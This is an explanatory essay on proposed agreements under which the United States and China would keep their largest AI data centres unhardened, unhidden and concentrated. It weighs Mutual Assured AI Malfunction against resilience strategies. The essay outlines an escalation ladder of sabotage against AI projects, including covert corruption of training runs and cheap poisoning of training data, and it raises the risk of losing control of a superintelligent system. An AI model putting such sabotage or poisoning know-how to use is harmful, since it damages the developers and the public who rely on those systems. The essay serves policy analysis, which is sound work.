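# Agreements to keep AI projects exposed to attack: limits on hardening and concealing compute as agreed mutual vulnerability

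## What an agreement to stay exposed would limit

An exposure limit is a possible arms-control agreement in which states would promise to leave their largest AI data centres open to attack by keeping them above ground, in known places, concentrated on a few campuses and without special defences. The obvious parties are the AI powers, the states able to build or host the most capable AI systems, today chiefly the United States and China. The idea comes from the nuclear age, when many strategists concluded that two rivals were safer if each could hurt the other and neither could prevent it.

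Suppose no such agreement exists, and satellite analysts in one AI power notice a deep excavation at a giant data centre in the other. The pit may be for water tanks or an ordinary commercial building, since at least one firm now markets an underground design for large data centres. Salivio (2026), in *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*, describes a plan for up to 1,000 megawatts of computing on 30 acres, which the vendor promotes on long-term cost, easier permits and less noise. The vendor hopes for its first deals in 2027, so these claims are about a design that has not yet been built. The pit may also be for a bunker, meant to protect the project from bombing during its most threatening stage.

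In the early weeks, all of these probably look much the same from above. If the analysts' government assumes the worst, it can attack only until the bunker is finished, so it has a reason to hurry. If it assumes the best and is wrong, it loses the chance to attack. An exposure limit would make the digging a breach whatever the motive, so a builder with innocent plans would have good reason to explain them before digging or to build above ground.

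### A few large, hot, fixed places

The idea depends on the AI industry's physical infrastructure. Developers train and run AI models on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Training a leading model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, on many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Short, fast connections make this easier, so builders put the chips close together.

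The best public figures are in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiled from satellite images, permits and company statements. In November 2026 the largest operating site on the list was the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of power capacity for computing equipment. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, had about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. About four in five of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's capacity could plausibly be between 740 and 1,450 megawatts. Sites may also draw less power than their capacity, and one campus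 may serve many users and jobs at once.

Computing capacity is becoming more concentrated. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and larger single sites make it easier to train more capable models. Owners also cannot move the machines at short notice. One reason, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, is that any rack of AI chips that draws more than 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, and older data centres cannot run such equipment without rebuilding. Connor Martin adds in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that most data centres sit above ground, are hard to conceal and, unlike bombers, cannot move away from a threat.

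Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a file on a Chinese campus in Inner Mongolia, shows how much an outsider can learn from satellite images. The analysts dated the clearing of the land to October 2023. They judged that the first building was running by June 2025, partly because spinning fans in its cooling towers left coloured smears in the images, and they treated parked cars as one sign of activity at another building. They estimated the campus's power at 170 megawatts by August 2026 and projected 351 megawatts for early 2028. That is about 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, according to the comparison in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Two countries could therefore leave their sites equally open to attack while one had much more computing capacity to lose.

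A rival might well halt one project by disabling the campus it depends on, but wrecking a whole country's AI industry would be a much larger undertaking than attacking "a few sites". The same catalogue covers 86 sites, which together hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. The rest is in places the organisation does not yet track.

### Four ways to put a project out of reach

A government that wants its AI project to survive an attack can harden it, hide it, scatter it or defend it. The United Arab Emirates is reportedly weighing most of these options. Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026 led officials there to reconsider a planned 5-gigawatt campus. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, from Reuters, cites anonymous sources who describe a switch from one ten-square-mile site to a network across the country, with air defences and some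 underground building. G42, the Emirati firm in charge, says that work is progressing as planned. No draft treaty text appears to be public, so we have to infer what an exposure limit would forbid under each heading from its purpose, which is to keep the project within a rival's reach.

Hardening means making a site more difficult to destroy, by burying it, reinforcing it or giving it an independent power supply. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* lists Emirati options that include blast-resistant concrete, additional backup power and cooling, and halls inside mountains for highly sensitive data. An exposure limit would presumably ban burying the covered sites and cap the other measures. It could hardly ban all protection, because many ordinary data centres already have blast-proof windows, doors that resist forced entry and vehicle barriers,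 intended to protect against terrorists with car bombs (Jones 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). Independent power is also hard to limit, because owners want generators to keep their sites running through storms. Yet if a site makes all its own electricity, a rival can no longer stop it by cutting the power, which is one of the less destructive ways to do so.

Concealment means hiding where a site is or what it does. A limit on it would ban undeclared sites above some size and coverings that hide a site's cooling plant from satellites. It would probably also have to deal with AI chips inside secret military bases. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, lists the mixing of AI computing with sensitive military facilities as an unsolved problem in international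 monitoring.

Dispersal spreads a project over so many places that no few strikes can stop it. An exposure limit might cap the number of sites on which one project may run, or require each party to keep most of its large-scale compute on declared campuses. Either rule needs a definition of a site. Epoch AI treats buildings with a common owner or operator as one data centre if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network joins them. That definition works for a catalogue, but a treaty would also have to cover network links, because distant buildings that can train a model together are, for this purpose, one dispersed project. Some military planners may want such dispersed projects, with the data centres underground. According to ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026), two companies are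 developing AI data centres that the US armed forces could bury quickly, using a truck-mounted drilling rig.

Active defence, such as interceptors and jammers, is strictly a form of hardening, but it needs its own clause because an air-defence battery can arrive by road, while a bunker takes years to dig. The clause would keep such systems away from covered sites. This would be difficult where a site is close to something else that needs defending, since air defences protect everything beneath them. The first phase of the Emirati campus, for example, is being built near an air base that hosts American troops, and no one would leave the base undefended to keep the data centre exposed.

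An agreement to stay exposed need not stop an owner from guarding its data. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and most supporters of exposure would not want terrorists to have it. But tight security also keeps a rival from learning how far a project has advanced, and the MIRI agenda raises the question of whether some kinds of security might do harm for that reason.

### The threat that exposure keeps alive

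Mutual vulnerability is a condition in which each side can do the other unacceptable harm and neither can prevent it. In the nuclear case the harm falls on cities, while in the AI case it would fall on the project. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) later defended it against its critics. The argument is that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate every other state. Rivals can foresee this and cannot trust promises of good behaviour, so they will prepare to disable any project that seems about to succeed. A state that expects its project to be disabled has less reason to race.

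The ways to attack a rival's AI project form an escalation ladder. The lowest step is espionage, which does no harm by itself but lets a state learn how far the rival's project has come and where it is weak. Next is covert sabotage, in which an agent or hidden code spoils a training run, or someone plants corrupted examples in the training data. Help Net Security cites research in which the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant as the training set grew, which would make poisoning cheap. Then come open or barely deniable cyberattacks on a site's cooling and power controls, and finally physical strikes with drones, missiles or bombs. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate one step at a time, so that the other side can see how alarmed they are and has time to stop.

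An exposure limit affects some of these rungs much more than others. Forty metres of rock stop a bomb but do nothing against a bribed engineer or a flaw in the cooling software. Concealment matters at every rung, since nobody can sabotage a site they have not found. The limit therefore mainly preserves the option of a physical strike. The lower rungs depend on that option, because a state that ignores a cyberattack has reason to fear escalation only if a more damaging attack remains possible.

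Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. Instead, a state holds back from racing because it expects to be denied the advantage it seeks.

The threatened attack would usually be called preventive. A preventive attack, such as bombing a half-built reactor, is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack, such as bombing aircraft that are fuelling for a raid, is made in the belief that the rival is about to strike. Writers on MAIM use the words loosely. The original proposal, as quoted by Mazarr in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, refers to "preventive sabotage", whereas Hendrycks and Khoja write of "AI preemption" and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The choice of word matters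 because governments and lawyers have been much more willing to excuse pre-emption than prevention as self-defence.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is the model for an agreement to stay exposed. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's missiles. Each left its own people open to retaliation, on the view that defending one side would frighten the other into building more missiles or firing them early.

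### Where opinion divides

Researchers have discussed an exposure limit, but no government appears to have proposed one by late 2026. The MIRI agenda suggests studying a ban on data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation, though this advice falls well short of a treaty. The United States may not yet have decided what it wants to deter. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the AI security field, calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap. It recommends a strategy that would discourage others from stealing or sabotaging American AI, which would be hard to reconcile with a promise to leave the sites open to sabotage.

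Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to supporting an agreement to stay exposed, because they think rival projects are safest when each side can see and reach the other's. Michael Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, takes nearly the opposite position. He wants the United States and China to pledge not to attack each other's AI progress, and wants the United States to hide, disperse, harden and actively defend its AI systems in case the pledge fails. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise puts resilience first. Others see both positions as ways of managing a race that should stop. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) argues for a treaty that bans large training runs, restricts research and sets up an international body to monitor compliance. Known and accessible data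 centres would also help inspectors under such a treaty.

Much of the disagreement is about how superintelligence would arrive. Hendrycks and Khoja fear a stage when AI systems conduct AI research without people and a small lead becomes overwhelming within months or years. Mazarr expects a thousand incremental steps, uneven across fields, with no single moment at which one state could impose its will. If he is right, a strike may never be worth its risks, and states that had kept their sites exposed would have accepted the danger for nothing. He also doubts that the threat is credible, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The count of sites given above supports that doubt if the aim is to cripple a nation's AI sector, but it favors his opponents if the aim is to stop one project at its main campus.

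Evidence could narrow other disagreements. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states can reliably observe each other's progress. If they cannot, a rival may know exactly where a data centre is and still not know when to worry about it. Exposed sites could strengthen or weaken crisis stability, the absence of an incentive to strike first when war seems possible, because a site that is easy to hit reassures the rival in quiet times but may tempt it to strike in a crisis. Much also depends on breakout time, the interval between a state's decision to abandon the exposed posture and the point at which a strike could no longer stop its project. With years of warning, the other side could protest, negotiate and prepare, but with only weeks it would again be under pressure to decide quickly whether to strike. Other states also have missiles,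 so each signatory would have to decide whether a promise made to its main rival still binds it when someone else attacks.

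## The case for agreeing not to harden or hide

The main argument for an exposure limit comes from the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Their warning against fortification follows from a longer argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence would threaten the survival of every other state, and so would a state that built it and lost control of it.
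2. Rivals are able to disable such a project before it succeeds, so each state holds back.
3. A project inside a mountain or at a secret site would be out of reach, and its owner would no longer need to hold back.
4. Rivals can foresee this too, so even rumours of hardening would alarm them.
5. States would therefore be safer with "formal understandings" against fortifying their AI projects.

"Formal understandings" could mean anything from a joint statement to a treaty. An exposure limit would be one of the stricter versions.

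### Why a state might want to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks and Khoja defend the claim about survival by describing what a monopoly on superintelligence might allow. A state with superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to escape nuclear retaliation. The possibility of losing control gives more states a reason to worry, because a system nobody controlled would endanger even allies that trusted the builder.

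Others doubt that a monopoly would bring domination. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and think it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Other states might also protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate against a country with much better AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that very fast progress makes it less likely that any government would remain in control of the result. This gives states less reason to fear a dominant rival but more reason to fear an accident, and either fear might lead a state to sabotage the project.

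Governments may not have these fears. The newsletter Import AI summarized a RAND study of preventive attack as saying that advanced AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers without concrete evidence will dismiss the danger as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. Their disbelief would also make an exposure limit hard to negotiate, since few leaders would bargain over a threat they didn't believe in. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and don't need a special theory of AI to start.

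Hendrycks and Khoja also think the means of sabotage already exist. Besides the size and heat of the largest data centres, they point to lax security at most AI laboratories and to supply chains for the best AI hardware that powerful states could block for months or years. These weaknesses might not last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that a stable balance of threats requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects, and that governments could deliberately increase both abilities. An exposure limit would be a way to keep those abilities from shrinking.

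### How a closing window could lead to an attack

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains that if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals can usefully attack the data centres or chip factories behind it only before the project is complete. A bunker brings that deadline forward, perhaps to years before anyone knows whether the project inside it will succeed.

A rival's hardening could lead a cautious state to attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that striking the rival's site now would do the state 30 units of harm, counting casualties, retaliation and diplomatic damage. The rival has begun to bury the site, and once it finishes, no strike can reach it. The state sees a 50 per cent chance that the buried project will then do it 100 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is 0.5 × 100 = 50 units, which is more than the harm from striking,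 so the state strikes.

Now suppose the site stays open to attack and the state sees a 20 per cent chance of having to strike later, again at a loss of 30. The expected loss from waiting is only 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the state waits.

Most of the difference comes from the option to strike later, rather than from the fall in the danger from 50 to 20 per cent. If the danger stayed at 50 per cent, waiting would cost 0.5 × 30 = 15, which is still half the cost of striking at once. An exposure limit could therefore prevent this attack even if exposure did nothing to discourage the rival from racing. But other changes to the numbers do reverse the result:

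| Situation | Cost of striking now | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival buries its site | 30 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Strike |
| The site stays open to attack | 30 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | Wait |
| The rival buries its site, but a strike costs 60 | 60 | 50 | Wait |
| The rival buries its site, but a strike has a 60 per cent chance of failing | 30 + 0.6 × 50 = 60 | 50 | Wait |
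| The rival buries its site, but the danger is only 25 per cent | 30 | 0.25 × 100 = 25 | Wait |
| The site stays open, the danger is 50 per cent, and the state misses half of all dangerous projects until it is too late | 30 | 0.5 × (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 100) = 32.5 | Strike |

The cost of a strike is probably the most doubtful number. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over activity that looks harmless. If a strike would cost more than 50, the state tolerates the bunker even without an agreement, so the exposure limit prevents no war. But the paper also notes that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It argues that a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially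 if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

The rival could also bury its site and make itself less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly commit not to trample its adversaries if it gained a decisive advantage. Such a commitment would lower the 50 per cent in the example, and any figure below 30 per cent would prevent the strike. According to the paper, a credible commitment is feasible when adversaries are unsure of American intentions, but very difficult when they are confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them.

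Exposure is not enough if the state cannot tell when a project becomes dangerous, as the last line of the table shows. Arnold's doubts about observing a rival's progress weaken the argument most here, because a state that expects to miss the warning has a reason to attack early even when the site is exposed. The example also leaves out the pressures of an acute crisis.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone, or even work

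The strongest criticisms of MAIM came soon after it appeared. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to take the forbidden action without crossing a certain line, and its rivals must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The state must believe that its rivals are both able and willing to carry out their threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the state hopes to gain, and the state must take both into account when it decides.

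Abecassis doubts that MAIM meets most of these conditions. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line where thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research, but Abecassis thinks this may leave too little time to respond. He also expects sabotage to slow a project without stopping it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and restart from the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept going more slowly.

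A determined state may risk a delay to its AI project for a chance at world dominance. To deter it, a rival might have to threaten something other than the project, for example with wider military attacks. Abecassis points out that this would replace deterrence by denial, which MAIM mostly relies on, with deterrence by punishment, which he considers more likely to escalate.

Wildeford and Delaney add that the threat of sabotage may not be believable. They cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its sites and make its progress difficult to judge. They admit this is risky but do not think it is obviously riskier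 than mutual sabotage without close coordination. They also list making AI intentionally vulnerable among the steps that might support MAIM, alongside a treaty with China and better ways to verify it.

Even if the prize is too great for threats to deter, the argument about the closing window still holds, since a state that can still strike later has less reason to strike now. The objection that strikes do not work, if correct, defeats both arguments. When an attack would probably fail, a state gains little by attacking before a bunker is finished and loses little by letting the rival finish it. In the example, a 40 per cent chance of failure is enough to remove the incentive to strike. Abecassis's evidence that sabotage only delays is suggestive but thin, since it comes largely from one computer worm and a few war games, and he grants that the war games are a limited sample.

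Better cyber defences create another problem. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a well-funded project might use so many AI systems to find and fix flaws in its software that even a major state could not break in. Tighter physical security might also defeat covert sabotage. Missiles would then be the only threat left, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". A ban on burying data centres would not help, because it would preserve the missile threat. A ban on hiding them might help, since in one of the paper's worrying scenarios a state fires missiles at the wrong data centre because its opponent has concealed where the real work is going on.

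### The reply to the critics

Hendrycks and Khoja answered these critics in September 2025. They argue that many of the complaints are about the race for superintelligence, in which poor information and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened states towards early attacks with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. On this view, hardening a site against limited sabotage may leave a rival with only larger and more dangerous options.

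Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state, because threats and limited attacks would slow the state's project and could steer it towards safer methods. They say most projections put the time from automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals time to respond. They want the arrangement to last only for some years, until states can build something easier to verify. This partly answers the objection in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence will be temporary because better algorithms and hardware will eventually make it possible to surpass today's most capable systems without giant data centres.

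Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state cannot spend on research the money it spends fortifying its project, so even a rival that ignores every threat will advance more slowly. They also argue that hardening reveals intent. A rival that keeps fortifying after refusing to negotiate, and after several rounds of escalation, would give other states "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Those states could then justifiably consider "sober next steps", which Hendrycks and Khoja do not specify.

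The claim about intent is too strong. A state that has just suffered sabotage has a defensive reason to harden its sites, whatever its ambitions. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be aggressive or frightened. If 90 per cent of aggressive states would harden after sabotage, but 60 per cent of frightened ones would too, then seeing the rival harden raises the probability that it is aggressive only from 50 to 60 per cent, which is weak evidence on which to risk a war.

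### What an agreement would add

Hendrycks and Khoja say that defending a leading AI project against all these threats would, in the near term, take so much time and effort that the project would become much less competitive. If they are right, most states will not try, and a treaty against hardening would forbid something few states want to do. Threats of sabotage might deter the rest. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay says that a state could, without an agreement, threaten to sabotage any project that tried to build a large underground data centre.

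The same commenter thinks that other conditions need the consent of both sides. States might have to keep their compute in a few places even after there is no technical reason to, or disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is doing. Threats of sabotage are poorly suited to enforcing such rules because they do not reach hidden sites. An agreement may therefore add more to those threats by limiting concealment and dispersal than by limiting burial. States would also give up the least by signing now, while hardening is expensive and large projects still need large campuses. The agreement would come under the most strain later, if either condition changed.

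An agreement could also make hardening better evidence of intent. If both sides had accepted exposure and had somewhere to take complaints, a frightened state might be much less willing to break the rules. Suppose only 15 per cent of frightened states would then harden, instead of 60 per cent. Seeing a rival harden would raise the probability that it is aggressive from 50 to about 86 per cent. But a government that is 86 per cent sure its rival is aggressive has less reason to wait.

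Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description better fits a bid for total dominance. Consent would also partly answer the objection, because two states that had both agreed to leave their sites exposed could hardly call the exposure itself unilateral or coercive. But getting that consent would be difficult, since the leading country would be giving up its chance of a decisive victory. Wildeford and Delaney warn that American politicians might portray negotiation under a Chinese threat as giving in to blackmail, and that MAIM could lock in the current balance of power.

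Satellites can detect digging, so a rule against bunkers would be easier to monitor than Hendrycks's suggested rule against automated AI research. It would therefore better meet Abecassis's conditions about monitoring and clear communication. But it would fail his condition that superintelligence be impossible to build without breaking the rule, because a state could build it in an ordinary warehouse. Abecassis would prefer deterrence to begin much earlier, when advanced chips are manufactured or concentrated in data centres.

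An exposure limit might even speed up the race. If fortification does take money from research, an agreement that spares both sides the expense leaves each with more to spend on AI. The effect would be small if neither side had planned to fortify much, but then the agreement would also prevent little. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to combine restraint on hardening with inspections and with clearer warnings about the kinds of AI research that would provoke sabotage.

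## The case for protecting AI sites instead

Michael Mazarr proposes an alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, under which the United States would do most of what an exposure limit would forbid. It would hide, disperse and harden AI sites, and join a mutual pledge not to attack. It would also learn as much as it could about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind. Most importantly, in Mazarr's view, it would make its AI industry and wider society hard to cripple. This would include building spare capacity in the industry, greatly improving society's cybersecurity, protecting utilities and practising how to cope with disruption.

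Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Protecting AI sites would make promises not to attack them easier to believe, since a government that expects an attack to fail gives up little by renouncing it.

Frelinger and Mueller take a similar position in their "AGI Rideout" strategy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. In nuclear planning, to ride out an attack is to absorb it before responding. The strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military forces. Resilience alone would not counter those forces, because protecting American data centres does not stop a rival from using what its own data centres produce. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course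 AI development takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

### What kept the nuclear peace

Mazarr objects to MAIM by contrasting it with the Cold War, when, in his account, peace held because neither superpower could attack first and escape retaliation. Each protected enough of its nuclear forces to strike back, though both left their cities largely exposed. Both also explored weapons suited to a first strike, but Mazarr says that senior leaders always recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile. He argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of this arrangement because it relies on each side remaining able to strike first.

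Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are holding MAIM to the wrong standard. Wildeford and Delaney, for instance, point out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line and that everyone can see the missiles coming. Hendrycks and Khoja say such conditions matter for retaliation, but MAIM relies on denial, so the saboteur doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike. Nobody has to know who did it either, because a developer that expects its project to fail has less reason to begin, whoever causes the failure.

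This answers the complaint that MAIM lacks a secure second strike, but not Mazarr's worry about stability. Two governments that can each attack first have reason to fear each other, whether the attack is called denial or retaliation. The point about anonymity is also hard to reconcile with the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, since an unexplained fault in a cooling system does little to show how alarmed the attacker is.

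Mazarr's comparison also has a weakness, because a missile that survives an attack can be used to retaliate, while a surviving data centre can only go on computing. He wants the victim to be able to retaliate with a wide range of tools, many of which, including nuclear weapons, do not depend on AI data centres. Hardening a data centre therefore mostly makes an attack less likely to succeed, and does much less to make the attacker fear retaliation.

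### Why the threat of sabotage might not deter

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr responded to MAIM in the month it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They doubted that a state could hit hundreds of targets, a point Mazarr later repeated, and they saw no obvious threshold at which to attack. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war. The Modern War Institute at West Point illustrates the intelligence problem with two surprises, the Soviet Sputnik satellite of 1957 and the cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Governments under this pressure would watch each other so anxiously that mistakes would become likely.

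The threat of attack is meant to discourage racing, but it might also give the leading state a reason to hurry. Mazarr says a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack.

Rehman and colleagues also argued that the threat of attack does little to deter a state from racing, an objection Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. The state loses its AI programme if it halts, and also if it carries on and is attacked. If winning the race is worth 100 units and sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, racing is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 units on average, before counting the expense. Halting is worth nothing, so the state races.

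But a state may not have to give up AI altogether to avoid an attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes a prediction from a recommendation that people often confuse with it. The prediction is that threats or acts of sabotage will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that the United States and China increase their AI capabilities slowly and together while each remains able to sabotage the other. Under this arrangement, a state that shows restraint keeps a valuable AI industry. If that industry is worth 40 units and sabotage would destroy all of it, restraint (40) is better than racing (10).

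The same numbers show why supporters of exposure worry about hardening. Suppose bunkers reduce the chance that sabotage succeeds from 90 to 50 per cent. Racing is then worth 50 units and restraint is worth 40, so the threat of sabotage no longer deters racing. With these values, restraint is the better choice only if sabotage succeeds more than 60 per cent of the time.

However, Rehman and colleagues do not consider an attack that destroys a whole AI industry credible. A smaller attack might stop one project and spare the rest of the industry. The state would then keep its 40 units even if its bid failed, and racing would be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46. It would race unless the attempt itself used up more than 6 units. Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly answer that it would use up much more than that, since they expect fortification to take resources from research. Still, the smaller and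 more believable the attack, the more their case depends on the resources used up by racing rather than the harm from sabotage.

### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Karl Mueller helped write both the 2025 commentary and the Rideout paper. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he divides the ways to avert attacks on AI development into denial, punishment and reassurance. The attacks he considers could target chip factories, power lines or the AI models themselves, and could involve bribing or killing researchers as well as bombing buildings.

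Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, through hardening, concealment, active defence, spare capacity and the ability to rebuild. An exposure limit would therefore remove much of it. Mueller sees two main drawbacks to denial. The owner pays most of the cost in advance, whether or not anyone ever attacks, and may slow its own AI work in doing so. Partial protection may also be worth little, because the attacker can target whatever remains weak, such as a bunker's unprotected power supply. Denial also works poorly against cheap attacks. An attempt that costs almost nothing may be worth making even if it will probably fail, which limits what hardening can do against hackers.

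A country can deter an attack by threatening a punishment that outweighs what the attacker would gain. The United States already has forces that could do this, and they probably do much to discourage a large missile strike on its data centres. A threat to damage only the attacker's AI industry in return may be too weak, because a country that is losing the race might welcome the exchange. Small or covert attacks are difficult to punish, because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible and a threat of nuclear war over one spoiled training run would not be credible.

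Reassurance makes it more attractive not to attack. Mueller cites Japan, which went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, as an example of what happens without it. As ways to reassure a rival, he suggests joint AI development, openness about intentions and, citing the original MAIM proposal, deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack. An exposure limit would therefore be a form of reassurance, though he doubts it would be easy to create. Exposure reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to deter bad behaviour. A few nuclear warheads can do that much damage to a society. The American AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to several private firms, so making it vulnerable enough would be physically and politically difficult.

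Governments can combine the three approaches, but only up to a point. "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure," Mueller writes. He advises reducing the apparent weaknesses that might invite an attack. He also wants the leading country to avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for its armed forces, and to discuss shared risks with its rival.

China may not want to attack American AI projects at all. Mueller notes that its leaders might prefer to let the United States go first, steal what they can from American research and concentrate on using the technology better. In that case, leaving sites exposed would reassure a government that was not planning to strike, and concrete and air defences would do little to stop espionage.

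### When protection alarms a rival

Mueller thinks that most measures to protect AI add little offensive power, so they need not make a rival feel less secure. This is convincing for backup generators and spare chips, but less so for a bunker around the country's most advanced project, because rivals fear the AI inside. Whether the bunker is harmless therefore depends on whether the project could produce a decisive weapon. Mazarr thinks it could not, at least not in one leap, so his confidence that hardening is stabilising depends largely on his forecast of gradual progress.

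Hiding is harder to defend, even on Mazarr's own terms. Resilient Equilibrium depends on the United States knowing a great deal about Chinese AI, yet he would have it conceal parts of its own infrastructure. If China did the same, both would know less and have more reason to assume the worst. In another chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do and intend. She suggests that a faster race could be safer if it were more transparent.

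Mazarr could drop concealment and keep most of his strategy. A government could declare every large site while still burying some and keeping spare capacity elsewhere. Rivals would know where the sites were but might be unable to attack them successfully. Supporters of exposure and supporters of protection could then both accept a ban on secret sites, though they would still disagree about bunkers and dispersal.

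### Whether the advantage would come gradually or suddenly

Mazarr gives several reasons to expect gradual change. Some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, are too complicated for much greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Testing discoveries and manufacturing the resulting products may also take years. Lawfare adds that weapons have historically spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and expects AI to spread faster still, so a temporary lead would bring little reward. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, rather than a sprint to AGI.

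Hendrycks and Khoja expect the decisive change to come from fully automated AI research, which they call "intelligence recursion". They cite Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has discussed doing a decade of research in a year or even a month, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thinks a temporary lead could become a durable one. Both executives have an interest in making their products sound important, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a government cannot base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

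Today's small lead may grow much larger once AI research is automated. Suppose one country is six months ahead when it automates AI research, and that research then goes ten times as fast. By the time its rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made another five years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the rival then speeds up equally, it stays six months behind on the calendar, which still amounts to five years of progress at the old pace. If automation only doubles the pace, the gap is one year's worth. The size of the gap therefore depends mainly on how much automation speeds up research, and slow experiments or a shortage of chips could limit that speedup.

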